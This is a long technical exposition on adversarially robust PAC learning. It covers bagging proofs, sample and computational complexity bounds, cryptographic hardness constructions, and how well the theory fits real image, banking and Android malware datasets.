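Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof starts with a sample of m examples on which some function in the class makes no robust error. For each of the 2^m subsets A of the sample, let h_A be the function that RERM outputs on A. Then h_A is right on every perturbation of every example in A.

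For each example i, the proof takes a vote among the 2^(m−1) functions whose subsets omit i and tests that vote on example i. The example is hard if the adversary can perturb it so that the vote is wrong, and z_i denotes one such perturbation. Two counting steps then show that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

**Many subsets produce many errors.** If example i is hard, at least half of the functions that omit it are wrong at z_i. These make up at least a quarter of all 2^m functions. On average, a function is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q points z_i. It follows that at least 1/16 of the functions are wrong at q/5 or more of these points. Otherwise the average would be below

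(1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

**No pattern with many errors can occur often.** We can assume that q is larger than d. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, functions from a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways. So among the subsets from the first step, at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) must produce exactly the same errors on the points z_i. There are at least q/5 of these errors. If h_A is wrong at z_i, then A cannot contain example i, because h_A is right on every perturbation of the examples in A. All these subsets therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two numbers gives

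2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. There are therefore fewer than 60d hard examples.

This bounds the risk on new inputs. If we add a random test example to m random training examples, each of the m + 1 is equally likely to be the test example. The expected robust risk is therefore at most 60d/(m + 1). For d = 1,000, about 600,000 examples bring this bound down to 0.1. The bound doesn't depend on the size of U(x), because the proof uses only one perturbation of each hard example.

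To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner repeats the procedure on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1 and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. No learner can improve the bound for all perturbation maps by more than a constant factor, because when the adversary can change nothing, the problem is ordinary learning, for which matching lower bounds are known.

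Bagging uses only the perturbations of the training examples. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues showed that learners of this kind can fail at every sample size. Their example has infinitely many pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative. Each pair has a third input between them that the adversary can reach from only one of the two, and for pairs outside its sample, the learner has to guess which one. But the class can label the middle inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and the 2026 theorem does not apply.

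### Noisy labels, proper learners and tolerance

In the agnostic setting, even the best function in the class makes robust errors, and a simple majority is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead record what share of the functions vote for label 1, average this share over different values of t, and use examples set aside for the purpose to choose the cut-off. If the best function in the class has robust risk R*, then with probability at least 1 − δ their classifier's robust risk is at most

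R* + C·( √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

for some constant C. To get within ε of R*, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are therefore enough, which is also the optimal rate in ordinary learning. If R* is close to 0, the bound is close to the realizable one. Montasser's bound for this setting has additional logarithmic factors.

A proper learner can approximate the majority vote if the class contains a function close to it. Suppose that for any collection of functions from the class, some function in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with the majority. Then, in the realizable setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri give a proper robust learner that needs on the order of (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For the 15 functions on 6 bits, the smallest such k is 15, because at most one function differs from the majority on each string,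 and the majority is the constant function 1, which is not in the class. In the larger versions of the construction, k equals the number of functions, so the bound becomes useless.

Before 2026, some researchers made the problem easier by allowing tolerance. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner tested the learner against one budget but compared it with the best function for a slightly larger one. This gave bounds nearly linear in d, which bagging now achieves without tolerance. Even with tolerance, proper learning can fail for classes of VC dimension 1.

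The new bounds are for the worst data distribution for each class, so robust learning can still require more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave an example in 2018 with two normally distributed clouds of points in p dimensions. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √p / log p. Both numbers are below the worst-case bound for halfspaces, which is proportional to p.

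### How often must the learner run RERM?

An exact vote over all subsets of the sample would require 2^m runs of RERM. Montasser proved that on the order of d* + log(1/δ) random subsets are enough, because the share of votes among that many functions is close to its true value at every input simultaneously. On n bits, at most on the order of n + log(1/δ) runs are needed. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting has to add its functions one after another.

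In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three functions, each fitted to its own independent examples, achieves the optimal rate. Robust learning can require many more functions. For every d, Montasser constructs classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which d* − 1 runs of RERM are not enough. However many examples the learner has, its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. The learner may combine the functions that RERM returns in any way, but it has no access to the rest of the class.

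The simplest case is d = 1, where d* = 3 and the learner may run RERM twice. The class has a huge number of functions, and on every input at most one of them disagrees with all the others. Suppose RERM returns f1 and f2. The target is almost certainly a different function, because so many functions fit the sample. Let u be an input on which only f1 outputs 0, and v an input on which only f2 outputs 1.

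| Input | f1 | f2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two returned functions gives u and v the same value, so they don't help the learner tell these inputs apart, but the target labels them differently. The perturbation map lets the adversary turn positive examples into u and negative ones into v. Montasser also shuffles the names of the inputs at random, so the learner can do little better than guess. A third function, f3, would solve the problem because it agrees with the target on both inputs, which makes the majority of the three right on both.

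This proof uses perturbation sets designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that Hamming balls require as many runs.

A learner without access to RERM can use an ordinary learning algorithm instead. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show how to turn any such algorithm into a robust learner in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and they prove this growth is unavoidable in general. For ten flips on 1,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 78.

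When the learner doesn't know U, bagging also reduces the number of calls to the perfect attack oracle from exponential to the Littlestone dimension times a polynomial in d and d*.

### Why conjunctions are still hard

An upper bound of order d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, is consistent with the lower bound for monotone conjunctions, because the two bounds use different definitions of an error and the realizable setting rules out the data used in the lower bound. Monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits have VC dimension 1,000, so the upper bound seems to make them easy to learn robustly, but under the exact-in-the-ball risk, 108 million uniform examples are too few when the adversary can flip ten bits and ε = δ = 0.1.

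If a function has constant-in-the-ball risk 0, any two inputs with different labels must be at least 2ρ + 1 flips apart. Otherwise some string would be within ρ flips of both, and the function would have to output both labels on it. When ρ = 10, the inputs must be at least 21 flips apart. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, including the uniform one, only constant functions meet this requirement, so the realizable theorem covers only constant targets for these distributions.

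For several classes, the realizable setting leaves nothing to learn under any distribution once the adversary can flip a bit.

- A non-constant monotone conjunction gets every positive example wrong, so if its risk is 0, all inputs must be negative.
- In a 1-decision list, one flip is enough to make any input pass the first test. The list can keep its answer throughout a ball only if that answer is the one attached to the first test, so all inputs must have the same label.
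- A parity on a non-empty list always has risk 1, so only the constant parity can have risk 0.

In all three cases, a learner can predict the label of its first example everywhere and have risk 0. The bound of order d/ε holds for these classes, but one example is enough.

The agnostic theorem allows uniform inputs, but its benchmark may be close to a constant function. The table shows this for a target of 20 variables and an adversary who can flip 10 bits.

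| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.59 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.000001 | 0.59 |

The classifier "always 0" has the lowest possible constant-in-the-ball risk, so a learner can meet the agnostic guarantee here without any data. The exponential lower bound applies to learners that must also predict correctly where the true label changes.

### A case with something to learn

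A majority function can satisfy the realizable condition even when both labels occur. Suppose the target is the majority of 101 of the 1,000 input bits, and every input has either at least 61 or at most 40 ones among those 101. Ten flips leave at least 51 ones in the first case and at most 50 in the second, so the adversary can never change the true label. Inputs with different labels differ in at least 21 bits, which is the minimum the condition requires.

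If all such inputs are equally likely, half have each label, so a constant classifier is wrong half of the time and the learner has to find out which bits matter. There are 2^999 lists with an odd number of bits, so by the bound for finite classes, RERM needs about 7,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.1. This number doesn't depend on the adversary's budget, as long as the inputs stay far enough from a tie. Since the adversary can never change the true label, the learner is robust in both senses.

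The condition is hard to meet for uniform data, because only about 5% of all strings are this far from a tie and the adversary can change the true label of the rest. The condition is much easier to meet when the classes form clusters. If each feature is independently present with probability 1/4 in harmless apps and 3/4 in malicious ones, fewer than one app in a thousand is on the wrong side of the majority or within ten flips of it. The realizable theorem does not strictly apply, but R* is below 0.001, so the agnostic bound is almost as good.

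Bagging does not improve RERM's guarantee for majorities, but it does for halfspaces, which can have any weights. There may be as many as 2^(n²) halfspaces on n bits, so for n = 1,000 the finite-class bound gives a sample size of about 6.9 million. Their VC dimension is only 1,001, so if some halfspace has robust risk 0, a vote of RERMs reaches an expected robust risk of 0.1 with about 600,000 examples.

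## When is there enough data but not enough computing time?

A learner can have enough examples to identify a robust classifier but still need too much time to find it. If a class has 2^1000 functions and one of them has constant-in-the-ball risk 0, RERM needs only about 7,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.1, but nobody could try 2^1000 functions one by one. Some classes have faster algorithms, such as elimination for monotone conjunctions or Gaussian elimination for parities. For others, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a robust classifier, even though the sample contains enough information to identify one and ordinary learning is trivial.

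### Hiding a hard problem behind the label

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives a simple way to build such tasks, which is to write the answer into the input where an adversary can overwrite it. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues turned this trick into a reduction on the hypercube. They start from any class that no fast algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense. For an adversary who can flip k bits, they transform each input x in two steps.

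1. Repeat every bit of x 2k + 1 times.
2. Append the true label c(x) as the last bit.

With k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new target ignores the last bit. It takes a majority vote in each block of three, which gives 101 again, and applies the old target c to the result.

Ordinary learning of the new task requires no data, because the classifier that copies the last bit is always right. But flipping that bit makes this classifier wrong on every input, so its robust risk is 1. The flip does not change the true label, so the label of 111 000 111 0 is still 1. Since k flips cannot change the majority in a block of 2k + 1 identical bits, the new target is constant on the ball around every input that can occur. The exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risks are therefore equal, and the result holds for both.

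Suppose a fast algorithm could learn the new task robustly. A learner for the original class could then use the labels of its training examples to transform them, and run the robust algorithm on the result to get a hypothesis h′. To classify a new input x, it would repeat the bits of x, put a 0 in the last place and output the value of h′ on this string. The label of x is unknown, but the string is either the correct transformed input or one bit flip away from it. If h′ has robust risk at most ε, h′ classifies both strings correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. The original class would then be easy to learn, which contradicts the starting assumption.

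The sample holds enough information because a learner with unlimited time can search the original class C for a function that fits the original inputs and apply it after the majority votes. The number of examples this takes does not depend on k, by the bound for finite classes.

A family of pseudorandom functions is a suitable starting class. It has one function for each secret key, and no fast algorithm without the key can tell the function's values from coin flips. With 1,000-bit keys there are at most 2^1000 functions, so about 7,000 examples again hold enough information. But for long keys, no fast learner can predict the labels of new inputs much better than guessing.

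Membership queries don't help if the original class is hard to learn even with them. The learner can answer any membership query about the new target by taking the majority votes and asking for the label of the resulting string. Local equivalence queries with λ = k don't help either when k is constant. Each ball around a training example contains only polynomially many strings, and the target is constant on it, so the learner can search for counterexamples itself.

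Repeating bits is inefficient because the adversary may flip fewer than one in every 2n bits. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the new inputs have 21,001 bits. An error-correcting code instead adds check bits that let a decoder undo up to k flips, and it needs far fewer bits in total. Gourdeau and colleagues mention BCH codes, which need about n + k log n bits, or roughly 1,100 here. The sample bound stays the same.

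In the hard tasks, each input contains its own label, so the distribution depends on the target, and most strings have probability zero. With n = 3 and k = 1, for example, only 8 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings can occur. The distributions are therefore not log-Lipschitz, and the reduction doesn't show that any class is hard under the uniform distribution.

### What the hardness rests on

Nobody can yet prove without assumptions that a learning problem of this kind takes more than polynomial time. Researchers therefore either restrict the learner or assume that some other problem is hard. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn restricted the learner to statistical queries. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over the data, with a small error, and the learner has no access to individual examples.

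Their inputs are lists of d real numbers. Along a few hidden directions, the two classes follow different distributions, which concentrate on separate sets of points but match many moments of the normal distribution (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). In all other directions, both classes are normally distributed. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, and an exhaustive search can find such a classifier from on the order of d examples. But the averages a learner can query are almost the same wherever the hidden directions lie, so it needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the errors in the answers are extremely small.

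Many standard methods, including logistic regression and gradient descent, fit the statistical query model, but nearest-neighbour classifiers and Gaussian elimination do not. Gaussian elimination solves problems that are exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues note that all known exceptions of this kind involve linear equations over finite fields, so a fast algorithm for their real-valued task would be surprising.

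Six months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction with a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's simplest task, one class consists of random n-bit strings and the other of outputs of a generator with n/2-bit seeds. For n = 1,000, there are at most 2^500 outputs, and the probability that a random string lies within 100 flips of any of them is below one in ten billion. The rule "output 1 if some generator output lies within 50 flips" is therefore almost always correct, even after an adversary flips 50 bits. But no fast classifier can do much better than guessing, even without an adversary.

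No fast robust classifier exists in that task. The paper uses a generator with a trapdoor to build a task where one exists but is hard to find. The generator's outputs come from repeated square roots modulo N = pq, and anyone who knows the primes p and q can recognise them. Recognising them without the primes would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, under which no fast algorithm can determine which numbers are squares modulo N. Adding the label as an extra coordinate again makes ordinary learning easy.

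*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) identifies a weakness in this construction, which is that the trapdoor recognises exact outputs but not outputs with flipped bits. A classifier that tries every string in the Hamming ball is fast only if the number of flips is constant, and it is an open question in number theory whether a faster method exists.

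Their own construction uses an error-correcting code to avoid the problem. Each input encodes a random string x and one extra bit, which equals F(x) in one class and its opposite in the other, where F is a pseudorandom function. The label follows, unencoded. Someone with the key to F can decode the input despite the adversary's changes and check the extra bit against F(x). Someone without the key has to predict F(x) once the adversary has overwritten the label. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

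They also built a task from parities. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination easily separates the two classes, and a learner can generate new examples of each. But if the adversary flips a few random bits, the linear equations no longer hold exactly, and the learner must solve learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

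| Basis for the hardness | Work | Changes that a fast robust classifier withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Learner limited to statistical queries | Bubeck and colleagues | Euclidean changes of constant length |
| Quadratic residuosity | Bubeck and colleagues | A constant number of flips |
| One-way functions exist | Degwekar and colleagues | m/8 flips in m bits |
| Learning parity with noise | Degwekar and colleagues | On the order of √m flips in m bits |
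| Some class is hard to PAC learn | Gourdeau and colleagues | k flips in (2k+1)n + 1 bits |

The last row uses the weakest of the cryptographic assumptions. If one-way functions exist, then some classes are hard to PAC learn, but researchers don't believe the converse holds. The 2021 journal version by Gourdeau and colleagues states the assumption more carefully, requiring a learning problem that is hard on average.

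### Hard robust learning would give us cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier that no fast algorithm can learn, then one-way functions exist, and so does secret-key encryption. In the proof, an adversary alters random examples from both classes. The altered examples of one class must differ substantially from those of the other, since a robust classifier can tell them apart. But no fast algorithm can distinguish them, because it could then serve as a learned classifier. A pair of distributions that differ substantially but that no fast algorithm can distinguish is enough to construct a one-way function.

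They conclude that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably a fast way to learn it. Otherwise, a task such as classifying photographs would yield a new encryption scheme, which would be very surprising.

The argument depends on a strict definition of hardness, as they acknowledge, in which a single polynomial-time adversary must defeat every fast learner. In PAC learning, a class counts as hard if every fast learner fails on some target and distribution, which may differ between learners. This difference explains how Gourdeau and colleagues can start from an assumption that may not yield one-way functions. Every practical learner could therefore fail on a natural task without this giving us any cryptography, for instance if each learner had its own weaknesses and no single attack worked on all of them.

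### Attackers with limited computing power

The adversary in these tasks needs almost no computation because it only overwrites one known bit or adds random noise, so limiting its computing power would not help the learner. Such a limit would help in other cases, because robust risk includes every error within the adversary's reach, even those that an adversary with limited computing power could not find.

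A classifier can be certain to fail against an adversary with unlimited computing time, yet face almost no risk from a fast one. Let f be a one-way function from k bits to k bits. Each input consists of y = f(u) for a random string u, with every bit of y repeated 2k + 1 times, followed by an independent random string w of k bits. The true label is always 0. The classifier reads each bit of y by majority vote and wrongly outputs 1 exactly when f(w) = y. An adversary with k flips can always cause an error by changing w into u, so the robust risk is 1. But k flips are too few to change the majority vote for any bit of y, so finding an error means inverting f, which no fast adversary has a realistic chance of doing for large k.

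In 2020, Garg and colleagues studied robust learning against computationally bounded adversaries. This approach helps little when the bits are independent, because the polynomial-time attack in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* works for every product distribution.

### Why halfspaces are easier

Fast robust learners exist for halfspaces under the constant-in-the-ball risk if some halfspace has risk 0. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel et al., 2020) shows that finding a robust halfspace takes at most a polynomial factor more time than checking whether a given halfspace is robust. This check serves as the perfect attack oracle, which returns a misclassified perturbation of an example if one exists.

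For bit flips, the check only requires sorting. Each flip changes the weighted sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the other flips, so the worst attack on a positive example is the ρ flips that lower the sum the most. Take the halfspace 3x1 − 2x3 + x5 ≥ 2 and the input 11001, where the sum is 4. Flipping bit 1 lowers it by 3, flipping bit 3 by 2 and flipping bit 5 by 1. Flipping bit 1 alone brings the sum down to 1, below the threshold of 2, so this positive example counts as a robust error. With 1,000 bits and ten flips, the learner sorts 1,000 numbers instead of checking 2.7 × 10^23 strings.

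A learner can then solve RERM with the ellipsoid method from optimisation.

1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a suitable set of weights.
2. Check the halfspace at its centre on every training example.
3. If the check returns a misclassified string z, every solution must satisfy a linear inequality that the centre violates. Cut away the half of the ellipsoid where no solution can lie, and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.
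4. Repeat until the centre passes every check.

This method needs on the order of n²b rounds for n weights that take b bits to write down. It works because the set of robustly correct weights is convex, meaning any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

Montasser and colleagues proved a similar result for many other kinds of perturbation, including small rotations of an image. For a halfspace, only the convex hull of the perturbation set matters, because a halfspace that gives every point in a set the same label also gives that label to all averages of those points. The learner needs a fast procedure that either confirms a point is in the hull or returns a plane separating the point from the hull. They also showed that any fast method for computing the robust loss of halfspaces can be used to build an approximate version of this procedure, so the procedure is close to a minimum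 requirement.

Products of bits make the problem much harder. A degree-2 polynomial threshold function compares a sum of terms, such as 3x1x2 − x4, with a threshold, so the effect of flipping one bit depends on which others are flipped. If the adversary can flip every bit, finding the worst attack is NP-hard because it includes the maximum-cut problem. For real-valued inputs whose coordinates may each change slightly, Montasser and colleagues cite a proof that RERM for this class takes more than polynomial time unless NP = RP, even when some function in the class has robust risk 0. The class is far more natural than the cryptographic examples, and ordinary learning of it is fast.

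### From fast RERM to fast robust learning

Solving RERM quickly isn't always enough, because a single function returned by RERM can have high robust risk on new inputs. The boosting method of 2019 avoids this problem, but for halfspaces on 1,000 bits it would need so many runs of RERM that it could not finish.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* shows that bagging needs only polynomially many runs of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) on n-bit strings. So if a class has VC dimension polynomial in n and RERM runs in polynomial time on it, the class can be robustly learned in polynomial time for any perturbation map, provided some function in the class has robust risk 0. With noisy labels, the reduction also requires a fast way to evaluate each function's robust loss.

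The reduction moves all the computational difficulty into RERM. In the task with repeated bits and an appended label, RERM has to find a function in the original class that fits the sample, so bagging doesn't help. However, slow RERM doesn't prove that robust learning is slow. Even without an adversary, an OR of three ANDs is hard to learn properly but easy to learn improperly.

### Noisy labels

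Robust halfspaces remain learnable in polynomial time if each training label is wrong independently with the same probability η below 1/2. Montasser and colleagues proved this for real-valued inputs of length at most 1, where the adversary can move a point by up to γ in an ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, and ℓ∞ takes the largest. A halfspace is robustly right on an example exactly when the point lies on the correct side of the boundary at an ℓp distance greater than γ, so robust learning becomes learning with a margin.

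The algorithm minimises a convex penalty that rises as a point moves towards the wrong side of the boundary. The usual penalty is zero for points well inside the correct side, so a few wrong labels far from the boundary can dominate the total. The modified version gives a small reward to points far inside the correct side. When the slope of this reward is roughly η, the rewards offset the damage from wrong labels on average. If some halfspace withstands changes of size γ on all clean examples, the algorithm finds a halfspace whose robust error on the noisy labels is at most η + ε for changes of size γ/2, or γ times any other constant below 1.

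This result covers bit flips only partly. Flipping ρ bits is a change of ℓ1 length ρ, so the guarantee applies if some halfspace is robust to every ℓ1 change of that length. This requirement is stronger than robustness to ρ flips, because an ℓ1 adversary can apply the whole change to the coordinate with the largest weight. For majorities, where all weights are equal, the two requirements are practically the same.

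*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) considers Massart noise, where the chance of a wrong label may vary between inputs but never exceeds η. When error is measured in the ordinary way, learning halfspaces with a margin is no harder under this noise than under constant noise.

If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, computing time becomes the obstacle even without an adversary at test time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relaxed the goal in two ways. The learner must withstand slightly smaller changes than the best halfspace, (1 − ν)γ instead of γ, and its error may be 1 + δ times as large, plus ε. (Here δ is an approximation factor, not the chance of failure.)

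The algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace misclassifies and passes it to an online learner. The example's label may be noisy, but while the halfspace's error is too high, the example is clean with probability at least δ/2. If the online learner makes at most M mistakes on clean data, about M clean picks in a row are enough. The proof guarantees success with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), so the algorithm has to restart many times. With δ = 0.1 and M = 100, this bound is about 10^(−162).

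M is of order 1/(ν²γ²), so the running time is exponential in 1/γ² when ν and δ are fixed. The number of examples grows only in proportion to 1/(ε²ν²γ²). For Euclidean changes with ε = ν = γ = 0.1, that is on the order of a million examples, which is manageable, but the guaranteed running time is far too long to be practical.

When each of d coordinates may change by up to γ, Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm takes time d^(O(1/γ²)). They proved that no proper learner can substantially improve the exponent if ν is a small enough constant and the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states, roughly, that even approximately solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. The result does not rule out faster improper learners, and it covers only ℓp norms with p ≥ 2, whereas bit flips correspond most closely to p = 1.

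### Can a computer evaluate the robust loss at all?

On the hypercube, a computer with enough time can always determine whether a classifier makes a robust error on an example by checking every string in the ball. For the exact-in-the-ball risk, it also needs membership queries. When there are infinitely many possible perturbations, a search can find an error if one exists but may never rule one out.

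*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) shows that this can make learning impossible for any computer, however long it runs. In one of its examples, the inputs are the natural numbers. The adversary can change the even number 2i into the odd number 2j + 1 if the i-th computer program halts within j steps when given i as input. Any single change is easy to check by running the program for j steps. But whether the adversary can change 2i at all depends on whether the program ever halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every program.

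Each function in the class outputs 1 on at most two even numbers and has the same value on all odd numbers. Suppose the data contain only 2i with label 1 and 2k with label 0. If program i halts, the odd numbers must get label 1, and if program k halts, they must get label 0. A proper learner must give all odd numbers the same label, so it would have to work out which program halts. The class has VC dimension 3, so a shortage of data isn't the problem.

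An improper learner can succeed in this case. To label 2j + 1, it runs program i for j steps and outputs 1 if the program has halted by then. If some function in the class has robust risk 0, at most one of the two programs halts, so this rule is correct on every number the adversary can reach. With noisy labels, improper learning doesn't always help. The paper gives another class that computable learners can learn in the ordinary sense and that learners with unlimited computing power can learn robustly. No computable learner, proper or improper, can learn this class robustly in the agnostic setting.

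Being able to compute the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a computable proper learner to exist in the agnostic setting. A learner may not need to compute the loss for the whole class, because it may be able to restrict itself to a part that always contains a best function and on which the loss is computable. And even if a computer can evaluate every function on every example, it may be unable to tell whether a better function remains among infinitely many.

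## What do the theorems imply for classifiers trained on real data?

Real datasets rarely satisfy the theorems' assumptions exactly, and datasets of yes/no features are often far from satisfying them. Photographs come closest, because images of different things usually differ by more than an attacker is allowed to change.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

A classifier can have constant-in-the-ball risk 0 only if the adversary cannot turn inputs from two classes into the same string or image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image collections. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

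| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack size, as required. (The SVHN training figure leaves out three faulty images.) Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes themselves are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class withstands changes of up to r. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data.

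The proof assumes that the classifier has access to the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only a sample of those images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that even in well-separated data, an image may be closer to an example from another class than to any example from its own, in which case a nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels it.

An attack can also produce images that the dataset does not contain. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), attacks made a leading CIFAR-10 model misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 images. After people and GPT-4 labelled the altered images, the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original object was unrecognisable or something from another class had appeared. Even if people recognised every image that the model got right, their average accuracy would be only about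 90%. The constant-in-the-ball risk therefore counts as errors some images that no longer deserve their old label, but about 1,900 of the model's mistakes were genuine.

The pixel measure is useless for yes/no features because any two different strings are at distance 1. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses the parity of all bits as an example of perfectly separated data. But in Hamming distance, parity is the least separated target possible, because flipping any bit changes the label.

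A few bit flips can change the prediction of one classifier trained on real data. It uses a bank's records to predict whether a client will open an account after a marketing call. Each "yes" in the client's record adds points, and the classifier predicts that the client will open an account if the total exceeds 7.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 2 |
| Called in the first quarter | 2 |
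| Called before | 4 |
| Previous call was successful | 2 |
| Employment variation rate below −1 | 4 |

A client with all five features has 14 points, but flipping the two 4-point features leaves 6. Checking the other cases shows that every possible client is within two flips of the opposite prediction. If this rule is the target and the adversary can flip up to two features, the rule's constant-in-the-ball risk against itself is 1 under every distribution, so the realizable theorems do not apply, however well the bank's clients separate in their original numbers.

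### Are real features close to log-Lipschitz?

The same table violates the log-Lipschitz condition. A previous call cannot have been successful if the bank has never called the client, so some strings have probability zero and no finite α is large enough. Turning numbers into yes/no features routinely creates strings with probability zero. For example, a second classifier for the same data uses features for whether an interest rate is at least 200, 400 and 500. If the last is "yes", the others must be too.

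*TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark, collects real datasets with known relationships between features. An extensive search found five that met all its criteria. The hardest is a malware collection with 17,584 programs, 24,222 features and seven constraints, each ruling out some combinations of features.

DREBIN, the Android malware detector, is a halfspace, and it fits the hypercube better than most systems because its features are yes/no answers. *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021) reports that the original dataset has 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 others. An app counts as malicious if at least two virus scanners flag it. *FeatureAnalytics* (2018) reports that DREBIN caught 94% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless apps.

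DREBIN's features are far from log-Lipschitz. It records separately which permissions an app requests and which of those it uses, so a permission is never marked as used without also being marked as requested. Many features are also extremely rare. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted the same kinds of features from newer apps and dropped every feature that only one app had, which still left 600,000. Cutting the list much further made the detectors significantly less accurate, so an engineer cannot simply delete the rare features to satisfy the theorem.

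If a feature occurs in two of the 129,013 apps in the original collection, α must be at least about 64,500. With 600,000 features and δ = 0.1, the general formula for elimination then gives a sample size of about 3 × 10^20 apps to guarantee finding a conjunction of just three features. The formula treats every feature as if it were as rare as the rarest, and learning a rule about common permissions would take far fewer apps.

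The positive results at log n flips therefore give no useful guarantee for data like these. The impossibility result for duplicated features fits such data better if nearly every app that requests a permission also uses it.

### Do worst-case targets look like real ones?

Moshkovitz and colleagues illustrate how much simpler real rules can be than worst-case ones. A decision tree that predicts the parity of 100 bits with 51% accuracy needs more than 10^28 nodes. But on most of the real datasets they tested, removing fewer than 12% of the points separated the classes by a modest distance. Removing a further 7% or less, on average, made the data separable by a halfspace. Rules with a few small weights, like the bank's, were about as accurate as the alternatives.

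Balanced classes alone do not remove the difficulty behind the exponential lower bound. The long conjunctions used to prove that bound look equally artificial, since they are true on about one uniform input in a million, whereas about 4% of the apps in DREBIN's collection are malicious and other datasets are nearly balanced. But suppose a decision list outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and otherwise outputs the value of a 20-variable conjunction of other bits. About half of all uniform inputs are then positive, yet a learner still cannot tell which conjunction applies when x1 = 0. Against an adversary who can flip ten bits, the lower bound on the learner's expected risk is still half of what it is for the conjunction alone.

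A rule can therefore be simple on most inputs but hard to learn in a rare region. Average accuracy reflects little of what happens in such regions, and attackers look for them. Other experiments are needed to find out whether real targets have many such regions, because tests of separability on ordinary data do not show this.

### Why can robustness need more data if it costs nothing extra?

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves that robustness costs no extra data in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Yet it costs a great deal in the 2018 Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the input is

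x = yθ + σg,

where θ is an unknown vector of length √p, g is standard normal noise in p dimensions and σ is of order p^(1/4). The learner has to estimate θ.

Suppose p = 10,000, σ = 5, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the learner averages the vectors yx over its sample. After one example, the noise in each coordinate is five times as large as the signal. But the classifier combines all 10,000 coordinates, so it misclassifies fewer than 0.01% of new inputs.

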